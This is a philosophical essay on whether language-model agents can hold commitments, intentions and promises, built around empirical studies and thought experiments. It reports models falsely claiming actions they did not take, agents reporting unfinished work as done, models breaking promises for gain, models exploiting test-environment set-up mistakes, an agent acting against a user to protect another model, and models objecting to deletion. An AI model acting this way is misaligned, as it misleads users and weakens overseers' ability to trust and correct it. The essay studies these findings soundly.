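The designer of a BDI agent programs in a rule for when it may drop a goal. Nobody writes such a rule for a language model, which learns its habits by predicting text and then, usually, from further training on answers that people or other models have rated. Researchers therefore have to test whether it keeps any commitments.

### Promises that nothing could carry out

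Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to remind her to pay the rent tomorrow morning, and it says it will do so at nine. The chatbot runs only when she sends it a message, so she won't get the reminder. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when neither the agent's tools nor the software running it would make the action possible. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user.

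They treat the chatbot's promise to Dana as a social commitment in Singh's sense, with the chatbot as debtor and Dana as creditor. Whether the chatbot can keep the promise depends on its tools and on four abilities: acting after the turn ends, scheduling later actions, remembering things between conversations, and obliging other people to act. Companies that deploy chatbots rarely tell the model which of these it has.

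Tang and colleagues call an empty promise a capability failure when the chatbot lacks the means to keep it, as when a chatbot without email says it will email a summary. Dana's reminder is a temporal failure, because the chatbot won't be running at the promised time. In an agentive failure, somebody else would have to act, as when a chatbot that can't contact staff says that a colleague will call. The researchers also count two other kinds of misleading reply. In a false action claim, the chatbot says "Reminder set" when it has set none. In an unanchored promise, the chatbot says it will remind Dana but doesn't use the reminder tool it has.

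The tests covered four models that anyone can download: Ministral 3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each model received 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries or memory across conversations. It answered them with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and with the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to staff. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the promises in the replies, and in most cases fixed rules then determined whether the model that made them could keep them.

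Without tools or information about their situation, the four models failed in 45.9% of replies. In 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, and in another 37.2% they made an empty promise. Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate (35.5%) and Ministral 3 the highest (59.7%). Basic tools lowered the average to 32.8%, a scheduler to 14.8%, contact with staff to 23.7% and a memory to 28.8%. Even with a memory, the models falsely claimed to have saved something in about one reply in ten.

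These rates depend heavily on the requests. Tang and colleagues wrote templates for about half of them because chat logs, in which people had mostly asked chatbots to write things, contained almost nothing suitable. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the templated requests but 26.2% of those taken from commands to voice assistants. The automatic checker also flags some replies that human readers consider harmless. After allowing for all such errors, Tang and colleagues still put the overall failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more.

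GPT-6.1 Sol did much better in a separate test. Without tools, it failed in 4.4% of replies and never falsely claimed to have done something, though it judged its own replies. It usually said what it couldn't do or told users how to get the result themselves.

The researchers also tried three remedies on the smaller models. They told the model the facts, for instance that it can't act between messages. They gave it rules, such as never to promise a later action that it hasn't scheduled. Or they ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. In the table, a needless refusal means declining something that the tools allowed:

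| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Rules | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

When models have a scheduler, rewriting their replies works well only because the new replies no longer promise things the models haven't scheduled. None of the remedies made models use the scheduler more reliably.

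Making promises they can't keep is poor evidence that models can't commit themselves. Someone who promises to ring tomorrow may be fully committed to ringing if she doesn't know that her phone is about to be cut off. Telling the models the facts removed nearly half of the failures, so many of them probably came from this kind of ignorance. But the models still failed in a quarter of replies even when told the facts. Someone who has just read that she can't ring tomorrow can hardly intend to, so these replies look more like polite phrases than statements of intention.

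Unanchored promises bear more directly on intention, since on Bratman's view a person who intends an end must also intend the means. When the smaller models had a scheduler, they failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked for a detail such as the time. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figure was 1.2%. So the models usually arranged the means to do what they had promised. But because the scheduler restarts the agent at nine, the agent need not hold on to anything overnight, just as the drinker need not once her neighbour has the car keys.

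### Promises a model could keep

Other researchers have looked at promises that the model could have kept. According to Tang and colleagues, Shin (2026) found that agents accept an instruction about how to do a task and then break it in the same turn, and Smyth and colleagues (2026) found that agents report work they did not finish. PM-Bench and TriggerBench test whether an agent that is still running acts on an intention when the time comes, and agents sometimes fail to. An agent that fails this way may have forgotten the intention rather than abandoned it, and the same is true of the students who never wrote their Christmas Eve report.

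Forgetting is a less likely explanation for broken promises in strategic games, because the promise is usually recent and the player has something to gain by breaking it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi et al., 2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. An inclinational agent would do the same whenever breaking its word benefited it. But more than a quarter of Vanberg's promisers also let down the partner they had made their promise to, and the others still provided good evidence that promises matter to people. If a model's instructions are to win as much as possible, breaking a promise may show only that it follows instructions, like the model that was told to score points in the fishing game.

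Vanberg's experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. An experimenter could give one copy of a model a record in which it had made a promise, and give another copy the same record with the promise attributed to a different player. The partner would expect the same in both cases, so if the first copy were more generous, the difference would have to come from the promise being its own. Even then, a rival explanation that hardly arises for people would remain. The model might keep the promise because it has learned to continue text plausibly, and in most stories and conversations people who make a promise keep it.

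A model's history can also influence its choices when it has promised nothing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the person receiving them. So an experimenter who finds that a model's earlier moves affect its later ones still has to show that a promise caused the effect.

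### A goal on a grid

Whether a model pursues a goal is easier to study when the goal is simple. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square, one move at a time. The model could see the whole grid, so it didn't need to explore or remember hidden squares. It always chose a best possible move when there were no walls, but did so only about two thirds of the time in the most maze-like grids.

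They then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting or rotating them, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a clear difference. When a locked door forced a detour, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

A useless key was more of a problem. With the door removed, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key about two thirds of the time and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that players collect keys.

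A wrong move might mean that the model had stopped pursuing the goal, or that it was mistaken about where things were. To tell which, the researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could correctly identify about three quarters of the cells and usually placed the model and the goal within a cell or two of their true positions. On this decoded map, 88% of the wrong moves in grids with few walls were best moves, compared with only 37% in the most maze-like grids. Many errors therefore seem to have come from an inaccurate internal map, with the goal unchanged.

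Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activity. It got the first move right 40% of the time before the written reasoning and 54% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. However, it got the first four moves all right more often before the reasoning (13%) than after it (9%), compared with less than 0.5% for guessing. The model's activity thus contained some information about later moves, but this became harder to read as the model settled on its next move.

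This is good evidence that the model was pursuing the goal, though it comes from a single model, and Arghal and colleagues have not shown that the decoded maps and plans cause its moves. It is not evidence of commitment, because the prompt told the model where to go, so it never had to choose a goal or stick to its choice. The model could also work out a new plan at each move, so finding a plan in its activity at one moment does not show that it keeps that plan. The restaurant experiment would be a better test, because the model would have to choose a goal itself and then either switch or keep to its choice at a small disadvantage.

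### Representations that resemble intentions

Some philosophers have looked inside models for intentions themselves. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses a paper that assesses two kinds of internal representation against five features of human intentions, relying heavily on Bratman:

- *Directive function*: A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there is supposed to change it.
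- *Distality*: An intention can concern next summer as well as the next second.
- *Abstraction*: An intention can leave details open, like the intention to get a well-paid job.
- *Commitment*: An intention settles on one of several incompatible options and resists reconsideration.
- *Planning*: An intention leads to further intentions about means and rules out others that conflict with it.

The first kind of representation is a function vector. If someone gives a model the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", it will probably answer "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found that such examples produce a pattern of activity that makes the model give opposites. When they inserted this pattern into a model that was given only the word "common", the model answered "rare".

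Williams's other case comes from Anthropic's research on its model Claude. The researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it added a line ending in "starving rabbit". An output feature for "rabbit", a piece of internal activity that makes the model more likely to output that word, was already active before Claude had written any of the second line. The feature affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

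Both kinds of representation influence what the model does, which is some evidence of a directive function. Williams has two reservations. First, on a stricter notion of function, a thing's function is what it was selected for, as hearts were selected for pumping. A model trained only to predict existing text generates none during that training, so its ability to steer its own writing may be a side effect. Second, a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and a feature active at that stage may describe the prompt without directing anything. Distality and abstraction are easier to find, at least to a modest degree. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that the representations can concern words at least ten tokens ahead (a token is a word or part of one), which is still much less distant than next summer.

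The evidence of planning comes mainly from the couplet. A feature for finding a rhyme activates "rabbit" and other rhyming words, much as a person's goal brings possible means to mind, and "rabbit" then constrains the rest of the line. *What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) found that altering a model's activity at the end of the previous line could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. It reports such planning even in models with a billion parameters. However, *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, found that probes could detect the coming rhyme in all three model families studied, but that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information at the end of the line. The two results may be compatible, because changing a rhyme by altering a model's activity shows that the alteration can affect what the model writes, but not that the model normally plans that way.

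Williams finds the least resemblance in commitment. Features for other possible endings, such as "habit", were active at the same time as "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. The model then assigns a probability to each possible word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Williams's illustration, the same prompt might produce "rabbit" seven times in ten and another rhyme the rest of the time. Nora could want two careers at once but could not sensibly intend both. By that standard, the features behave more like competing desires than like an intention.

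Williams concludes that models have states that resemble intentions in some ways and not in others, and doubts that there is a clean answer to whether they *really* have intentions. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Williams and several colleagues are more positive in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which argues that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art. The word has several meanings in this literature. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses it for the rich internal state a model has before it produces any piece of text, and most of that state is lost when the model produces words. An agent could have an intention in that sense without having settled on anything.

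Friedman and Duede think Williams is too quick to treat the competing rhymes as evidence against commitment. Good planners keep a Plan B in mind and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. For example, someone who intends to take the train may pack lightly in case she has to cycle. A second rhyme that influences the line might likewise be a fallback.

But a person with a Plan B has still chosen Plan A, and she turns to the fallback when something goes wrong. The model can end on "habit" when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit", simply because of random sampling. The words already written may do more to settle the ending. After "like a starving", few rhymes still make sense, whatever is happening inside the model. Because the earlier words narrow the later choices, this resembles precommitment more than a decision.

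The couplet also leaves half of Williams's criterion untested, because nobody gave the model a reason to reconsider. Researchers could make another ending slightly more attractive halfway through the line and see whether the model kept its first choice when it had no strong reason to change. Even if it did, the test would show persistence over only a few words.

### From the inside to behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether models have intentions depends partly on what having a mind requires. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these states best explain its behaviour. Coding agents fit this view well, since they divide a job into parts, often write out a plan and follow it, and try again when a test fails. *Representationalists* also require internal states that play the right roles. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models represent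 the world, but find it unclear whether these representations guide action steadily enough.

They mention several complications. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, its training seems to produce shallow habits more than real deliberation about norms, and it typically starts each session with no memory of the last. A memory tool like the one Tang and colleagues tested partly solves the memory problem. They consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does.

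One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so an agent writing poetry on Monday and one playing chess on Tuesday don't have to share any goals. That would save the claim that models have intentions, but an agent that lasts for one conversation could not keep its word to Dana the next morning. Another reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the changing behaviour. This would explain why a chatbot promises Dana a reminder and why it drops a plan as soon as she sounds annoyed. But it would explain both by a single standing desire, which is how an inclinational agent works. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of intentions open and call for more research on how far a model's plans survive changes in its prompts.

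They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede doubt that inspection will be enough. They point out that a person can *accept* something as a basis for action without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. A probe that detects what a model treats as true may not distinguish acceptance from belief. With people, we can tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede add an example from neuroscience: nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, because one first has to see what birds do with their wings.

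They therefore want researchers to begin by changing a model's training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation and observing how it behaves. They also allow internal evidence, but think it makes sense only in light of what the system does.

The same difficulty arises for commitment. A feature that keeps a goal active for a thousand steps might be a commitment, a strong desire or a stored target like the delivery robot's. To tell them apart, an experimenter could keep the goal just as attractive and change only whether the model's promise still holds, for example by having Dana release the model from it. If the model treated its promise as a reason, the release should affect its behaviour. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) give a formal definition of intention that lets researchers infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. Tests like Dana's release are still needed, because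 the definition concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts, meaning its reasons for a present choice, and an agent can have those without having decided anything beforehand.

Behaviour is also limited as evidence of commitment. A model that has learned from human writing can apologise fluently for going back on its word, so an apology from a model is weaker evidence than a guilty look from a three-year-old. Friedman and Duede note that models' accounts of how they work are often misleading. Internal evidence could help. If researchers found a representation of the promise separate from that of the goal, they could suppress the representation of the promise and see whether the model still did what it had promised.

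### Openings in a test environment

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, automated monitors searched the records of recent internal tests of unreleased models for cases where a model had escaped its test environment. In tests run with the company's own containment tools, they found no model that had escaped to reach something it wasn't meant to. They did find that models had exploited various mistakes in how the environments were set up.

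These cases do not show that the models were committed to their tasks. If the models used the mistakes to get their tasks done, they did persist, but the delivery robot would also persist at its closed corridor. A model might also persist because its training rewarded finished tasks, or because it did not recognise the opening as a mistake. The cases also do not show how often models persist, since the monitors were looking for escapes and faulty set-ups, not for models that stopped at an obstacle.

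It is equally unclear what the model would have been committed to. It might have been the user's request, a high score or some aim of its own. Models do not always side with the user, since Anthropic has also described agents that acted against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. A model that did not exploit such an opening could have been just as committed, but to staying within its limits.

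Repeating such a task with one thing changed at a time would be more informative. For example, the user could cancel the request just before the model reached the opening. If the model still went through it, its commitment to the user would be very unlikely to explain why it continued.

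## Whether an artificial agent could commit itself to ends of its own

In most tests of language models, a person sets the goal. Cases where nobody has set a goal are better for examining whether an agent could bind itself to ends of its own.

Suppose a town library gives an AI agent €10,000 to spend over a year on whatever will do the library most good. The agent is a language model with a memory file and access to suppliers. It could have the town's old newspapers scanned, which would preserve crumbling records, or buy new children's books, which would reach many more readers. Neither project seems better, and a small discount on the scanning would not settle the matter. In January the agent chooses the newspapers and records the choice in its memory file. In June a publisher offers it a good price on picture books, but the agent carries on with the scanning.

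The project has persisted. Several arguments aim to show that the agent cannot also have committed itself to it.

### Hard choices

On Ruth Chang's theory, the two projects are on a par, and a person who commits to one of them creates a will-based reason for choosing it. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk in which Chang argued that machines can never replicate this ability. The argument runs roughly as follows:

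1. When options are on a par, only an actual commitment can make one of them the better supported. A correct prediction of a commitment cannot.
2. A machine can predict a person's commitment but cannot make one.
3. So a machine cannot make either option the better supported.

The first premise rules out relying on predictions. Suppose the librarian would have committed to preserving records if anyone had asked her, but nobody did. The system predicts this and starts giving preservation more weight. A month later, it has to choose between repairing old maps and starting a reading club. The librarian, who has committed to nothing, would find this choice hard, but the system ranks the maps first without telling her. Its values now differ from hers, even though its prediction was right.

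Chang therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and return them to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes hard choices from cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, where nothing about how the options compare rules out tossing a coin. Chang thinks that how the options compare in a hard choice does rule it out. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build simplified versions of such a system. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would work out which values matter most. The committee's answer would affect both that appointment and how the system treats later candidates.

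The design has a practical limit. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey and could not safely hand them all to the driver. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer raised a different doubt by suggesting that if machines go wrong only in hard choices, their decisions may mostly be fine. Chang compared the machines to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. The choices may not be bad, but the child becomes the person her parents wanted.

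That is a good reason for people to make their own hard choices, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could not make a commitment for itself. Chang told Cherwell that machines can't exercise this power "for us", but neither can a sister or a neighbour. The second premise excludes the library's agent only if it means that a machine has no will of its own to put behind anything. Parity cannot support that claim, because it is a relation between options, not a fact about the chooser.

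Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, offers a different kind of support. Machine learning trains a system to maximise or minimise a single number, and any number is greater than, less than or equal to another. Since there is no fourth relation to represent parity, Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices. One of his examples is choosing a definition of fairness for a hiring algorithm. Several plausible definitions conflict in nearly all real cases, and he thinks only people can commit to one.

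Wang agrees that a single score cannot represent a hard choice, but suggests using several. The agent would contain a set of scoring models that weight its objectives slightly differently, and it would prefer an option only if all the models did. Suppose the newspapers score 4 for readers reached and 9 for lasting value, while the children's books score 9 and 4. Better scans would raise the newspapers' lasting value to 9.5. Three models might then give these totals:

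| Weight on readers reached | Newspapers | Children's books | Newspapers, better scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The models disagree about the original projects and still disagree when the scans improve, so the agent treats the choice as hard in both cases. If the projects had been equal, the better scans would have settled the choice. Wang has not built such a system, but the proposal suggests that Goodman's limit applies to systems with a single score, not to all machines.

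An agent can recognise a hard choice without resolving it. For Wang, it resolves the choice only if it changes its own objectives through deliberation and so comes to prefer one option. Tossing a coin would pick a project but leave the agent without a preference. Wang takes it as fact that current systems cannot change their objectives as people do. Some can modify their own rewards, but only within a learning procedure that people designed for their own purposes. Wang thinks it is too early to rule out an AI that can change its objectives in this way, but doubts whether anyone should want one, since it would be harder to understand and might come to pursue harmful objectives.

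It seems easy for an artificial agent to change its own preferences. After choosing the newspapers, the library's agent could discard the two models that did not favour them, and it would then prefer similar projects in future. It would have given itself this preference if it chose which models to discard by deliberating, whereas a random choice would only have left it with a lasting preference by chance. But a Humean would call even the deliberately chosen preference a desire, and the agent could discard it in June as easily as it had acquired it. An agent could therefore solve Wang's problem without being bound by anything.

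### Whether robots have the authority

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that robots lack "normative powers", the authority to create reasons or duties by deciding, as people do when they make promises or pass motions at meetings. They add that people cannot use these powers on a robot's behalf.

If a designer programs the library's agent always to favour preservation over readership, the agent no longer faces a hard choice between them, but it will face new ones elsewhere, for example when somebody offers a slightly better set of children's books. The designer may also have no right to decide the matter, just as someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election but is not exercising the voters' power. Users have that right, but they have no opportunity to use it unless the agent consults them, and a delivery robot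 that phoned its user whenever it met a hard choice would no longer be fully autonomous.

These points about designers and users are convincing, but Laitinen and Sahlgren mostly assert that robots lack the authority. They say that a robot has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect. The library could give its agent authority to set spending priorities, and the staff would then have a reason to order a scanner when the agent chose the newspapers. But this authority would be over the library's ends, and the library could withdraw it. Whether the agent has authority over ends of its own depends partly on whether it can have such ends, which is the question here.

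Laitinen and Sahlgren also criticise Chang for connecting normative powers so closely with parity. People can promise to do things they would otherwise have sufficient reason not to do. Similarly, the drinker could resolve to abstain even though abstaining was clearly better. So even a machine that could not recognise parity might be able to commit itself in other cases.

### Owning an output

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues from how language models work. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, but the part of the argument about commitment can stand alone:

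1. An agent can commit itself only if its states mean something to the agent itself and it can take its actions as its own.
2. A language model produces its outputs through a mapping from text to text, which it has learned from statistical patterns in data.
3. A system that works in this way has no states that mean anything to it, and it does not take its outputs as its own.
4. So a language model cannot commit itself.

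Keshet explains the first premise with a thermometer. If it shows 22°C in a freezing room, it is faulty, but it has not made a mistake, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, because her thought is about the yard whether or not anybody interprets it. Keshet holds that an intention to keep a promise must have meaning for the agent in the same way, so that she can later recognise that she has kept or broken it.

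The title is right that picking a word at random is not choosing it. But the software can be set to take the most probable word every time, and Keshet would not count that as choosing either. The argument therefore depends on the learned mapping, not the sampling.

Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, would reject the third premise. On their view, a state is a commitment if it results from a decision, ends deliberation, guides later planning and makes the agent treat giving up as a lapse, whether the state consists of neurons or numbers. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs as a person from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Many functionalists would agree, because they also care about what happens between input and output. They would ask whether anything inside the library's agent plays the role of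 a commitment, and describing the whole process as a learned mapping does not answer that question.

List (2024) makes a related point about levels of description in *Can AI systems have free will?*. Describing a person as a system of firing neurons doesn't rule out that she went to work because she had promised to. Likewise, describing a model's algorithm leaves open whether it can also be truly described as having beliefs and goals.

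The argument may also exclude people. A brain turns inputs into outputs too, in ways that genes, parents and schools have shaped. If people can't own what comes from a mapping they didn't choose, they don't own their commitments. Keshet does not want this result, and allows that meaningful states may be physical and that free will may be compatible with determinism. So the difference between people and models must lie in something else. Keshet suggests several candidates, including contact with the world through the senses, a unified point of view, and an ability to respond to reasons as reasons.

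A system could have some of these without the others, and experimenters could test for at least some of them. Keshet says that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. An experimenter could show the model both statements and see whether it withdraws one and sticks to the correction in later conversations. If owning a commitment requires some further inner meaning that has no effect on behavior, nobody could detect it in an artificial system or in a human colleague.

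### Ends that somebody else set

The library's agent might play the role of a committed agent and still be serving other people's purposes. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack autonomy for this reason:

1. An agent's ends are its own only if it can set and rank them, and can critically revise the values behind them.
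2. Programming, training data and feedback impose a current AI system's ends on it, and it cannot critically revise them.
3. So it only carries out ends that others have given it.

They compare such systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and sincerely endorse values that others imposed on them. They do not rule out that future systems could do better.

The second premise makes two claims, one about where the system's ends came from and one about whether the system can change them. Where an end came from cannot be decisive. Formosa and colleagues themselves credit a bacterium with a basic form of agency because it pursues its own survival, even though it did not choose that goal. People do not choose to need company or to dislike pain either. As List observes, a judge who holds somebody to a contract doesn't ask whether that person controlled everything that formed their character.

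The comparison with oppression does not count against commitment either. A woman whose family taught her that a daughter must put her parents first may vow to look after them, and keep the vow for decades despite giving up a great deal. She certainly treats herself as bound by the vow, even if one can doubt that it was fully autonomous.

List proposes three conditions for free will that do not depend on where an agent's goals came from. An agent must act on goals and beliefs, sometimes have alternatives to choose from, and control what it does. To judge whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we need to describe it in these terms to explain its behaviour well. A chess computer does not qualify, because we can explain its moves equally well by saying that it follows a fixed rule. The library's agent may qualify if it is too complex for us to explain in that way in practice.

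List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can still have alternatives, because many different detailed states of the computer can correspond to the same beliefs and goals. Some of those states may lead to scanning and others to picture books, so both are possible relative to what the agent believes and wants, even though each detailed state permits only one. List also considers the objection that most AI systems act only when someone prompts them. The library's agent needed an instruction before it did anything, but List compares such agents to hibernating animals, which are still agents when they wake.

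List's test of control requires that the agent would not be scanning the newspapers if it did not aim to preserve them, and that it would still scan them if it had that aim in other, similar circumstances. The second requirement is hard for language models to meet because they are so sensitive to wording. If the agent would have bought picture books when the publisher phrased its offer differently, its aim did not control its choice.

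List's conditions answer the objection that trained systems only execute given ends, but inclinational agents can meet all of them, so the conditions do not distinguish commitment from desire. One could adapt the test of control to do so by considering what the agent would have done without its January decision, if its information and preferences about the two projects had stayed the same. If it would still be scanning newspapers in June, the decision did not control what it did.

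All that remains of the argument from given ends is the requirement that an agent be able to revise those ends. It cannot require revising all of them at once, since even a person can question some of her values only in light of others. But the library's agent should be able to give up its aim of scanning the newspapers if it learns that the national archive has already scanned them. It should also be able to notice when two of its aims conflict and change one of them.

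An agent can set an end of its own to serve an aim it did not choose. Nora chose philosophy partly as a way of having a worthwhile life, an aim she had probably never chosen. The library told its agent to do good but did not mention newspapers, so the scanning project could be the agent's own in this modest sense, even though it serves a wider purpose that the library supplied.

### Whether it is still the same agent

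The agent that scans newspapers in June can be keeping January's commitment only if it is the agent that made it. This suggests another argument:

1. An agent's commitment to itself binds only that agent.
2. The separate conversations and copies of a language model do not make up one lasting agent.
3. So a commitment made in one conversation or copy does not bind the others.

Even within a short period, an agent needs some unity. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) argues that AI systems become more like agents as they get better at making their goals work together. In a summary of the paper, *Representation and Agency*, Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and her friends' good opinion. She has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, or her actions will keep undoing each other. The library's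 agent would undermine itself like this if it bought a scanner on Monday, sold it on Tuesday to pay for picture books, and bought another on Wednesday.

Shea treats unity as a matter of degree, since people are often inconsistent too. More complex agents need better ways to maintain it because they have more ways of working against themselves. An agent whose priorities shift within days is unlikely to keep a decision for months. But an agent's priorities could also be stable because its desires are steady.

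It is harder for a language model to remain a single agent over months. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating language model agents as normal agents, points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs and that several agents can run on one model. Someone who sends two queries may be unable to tell whether the same agent answered both. If the library's agent had no memory file, the June conversation would contain no trace of the January decision. The model might choose the newspapers again because its training inclines it to, but it would not be keeping to its January decision.

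The case is different if the agent has a memory file. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes a test in which an agent goes through 32 fresh conversations, each of which loads its stored identity but none of the earlier dialogue. Whatever lasts from one conversation to the next must therefore be in the stored state, not in the model's weights. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further and holds that an agent consists of its identity, memory and executable code, and can survive a change of model. On this view, the library could switch to a new model in April and still have the same agent in June.

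Companies offer some support for this view, since they honour contracts long after everyone who signed them has retired. But a new model might read the January entry and give it no weight, in which case the commitment would still be on record but would no longer guide what the agent does.

Gradual change raises a different problem, because small changes can add up to a large one. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines an agent's continuity from one step to the next as 1 minus the distance between its successive states, on a scale from 0 to 1. It counts the agent as identifiable while its state stays within a set distance of a reference state. Suppose the library's agent changes by 0.05 every month, always in the same direction. Its continuity stays at 0.95, but after a year the agent is 0.6 away from its starting state. If the permitted distance from that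 state is 0.2, the agent stops being identifiable in the fifth month. People also change gradually, and we still hold them to old decisions. For a commitment, whether the January decision survives matters more than how much else has changed.

Suppose that in March the library starts a second copy of the agent from the same memory file, so both copies have a record of choosing the newspapers. Whether the copies say they are the same agent may depend on the self-conception researchers have given them. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models had a self-conception that included anything with the same parameters and tools. They recognised an identical deployment as themselves in 85–100% of responses and accepted being replaced by it in 75–100%. They rarely accepted replacement by an unrelated deployment, though one model did so half the time. In four of the five models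 tested, versions that identified only with their parameters objected more often to the deletion of those parameters.

Suppose one copy learns that the national archive has scanned the newspapers, and drops the project. If the other never hears of this and goes on scanning, there are now two commitments with a common origin, and the copies may soon spend the same budget on conflicting aims. If the copies share their decisions, so that the project continues or ends for both, they act as one agent with respect to the newspapers. Their commitment then resembles Gilbert's joint commitments, except that the copies never agreed to anything with each other. The second premise is therefore true only of some systems, depending on how they store and share their decisions.

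A shared record is still not enough. Somebody could type into the memory file that the agent had decided in January to buy only books about golf. If the agent complied, it would be keeping a decision that nobody had made. Even if the entry were genuine, the agent in the June conversation might treat it only as advice from a well-informed predecessor. To be bound by the decision, the agent has to treat it as its own.

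### Conditions a system could meet or fail

Some requirements remain after these arguments, and an experimenter could check whether an agent meets each one. The agent need not recognise parity, because people can also commit themselves when one option is better. It also need not have chosen all of its values, since nobody has.

| Condition | The library's agent meets it if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
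| It settles the end itself | Its instructions leave several projects open, and its own deliberation leads it to one | Its instructions or a random draw determine the project |
| The decision controls what it does | It would be less likely to resist the publisher's offer without the January decision, given the same information and preferences | It would resist the offer just as often |
| It can revise the end for reasons | It drops the project when the newspapers turn out to be scanned already, but not when someone merely rewords the offer | It carries on regardless, or gives up because of the wording |
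| It treats the decision as its own | Its own decision has more hold on it than the same decision by a previous agent | It gives both the same weight, as information |
| The decision reaches the agent that acts | A genuine decision, or a later release from it, passes to every conversation and copy that acts on it | Conversations lose the decision, or copies go on after a release |

The delivery robot facing the closed corridor fails the first condition because somebody else assigned it the parcel. It also fails the fourth because nothing in its program distinguishes its own decisions from anyone else's. A chatbot without memory fails the fifth as soon as the conversation ends.

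The library's agent would be easier to test than a person, because an experimenter could copy it in May and change the January entry in one copy. She could keep the whole comparison and change only the last line, so that one copy reads that it chose the newspapers and the other that it ran out of time before choosing. Deleting the entry might also remove what the agent had learned about the projects. To test the fourth condition, she could borrow from the adapted version of Vanberg's experiment and, in a third copy, attribute the choice to the agent that had the job before. She would then send all three the publisher's offer many times, in different words, and count how often each kept scanning.

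## Whether an artificial agent could make a promise and answer for it

Priya has bought a faulty kettle from an online shop and wants her €60 back. The shop's customer-service agent is a language model that can look up orders and make payments. Priya tells it she will post the kettle that afternoon, and it replies, "I promise you'll have your refund by Friday." On Saturday the refund still hasn't arrived.

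Promises are speech acts, things people do by speaking. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr calls the obligations that promises create "directed", because the promiser owes them to a particular person, as Maya owed Oskar her help with moving house. A human clerk who promised Priya a refund would therefore have to understand that she now had a claim, try to meet it, and answer to her if the money didn't come. *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014) discusses designing robots that make commitments, are motivated to honour them and expect the same of others, so such a robot would also count on Priya to post the kettle.

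Many chatbots promise things that their software could never carry out, but this agent can make payments, so it could have kept its word.

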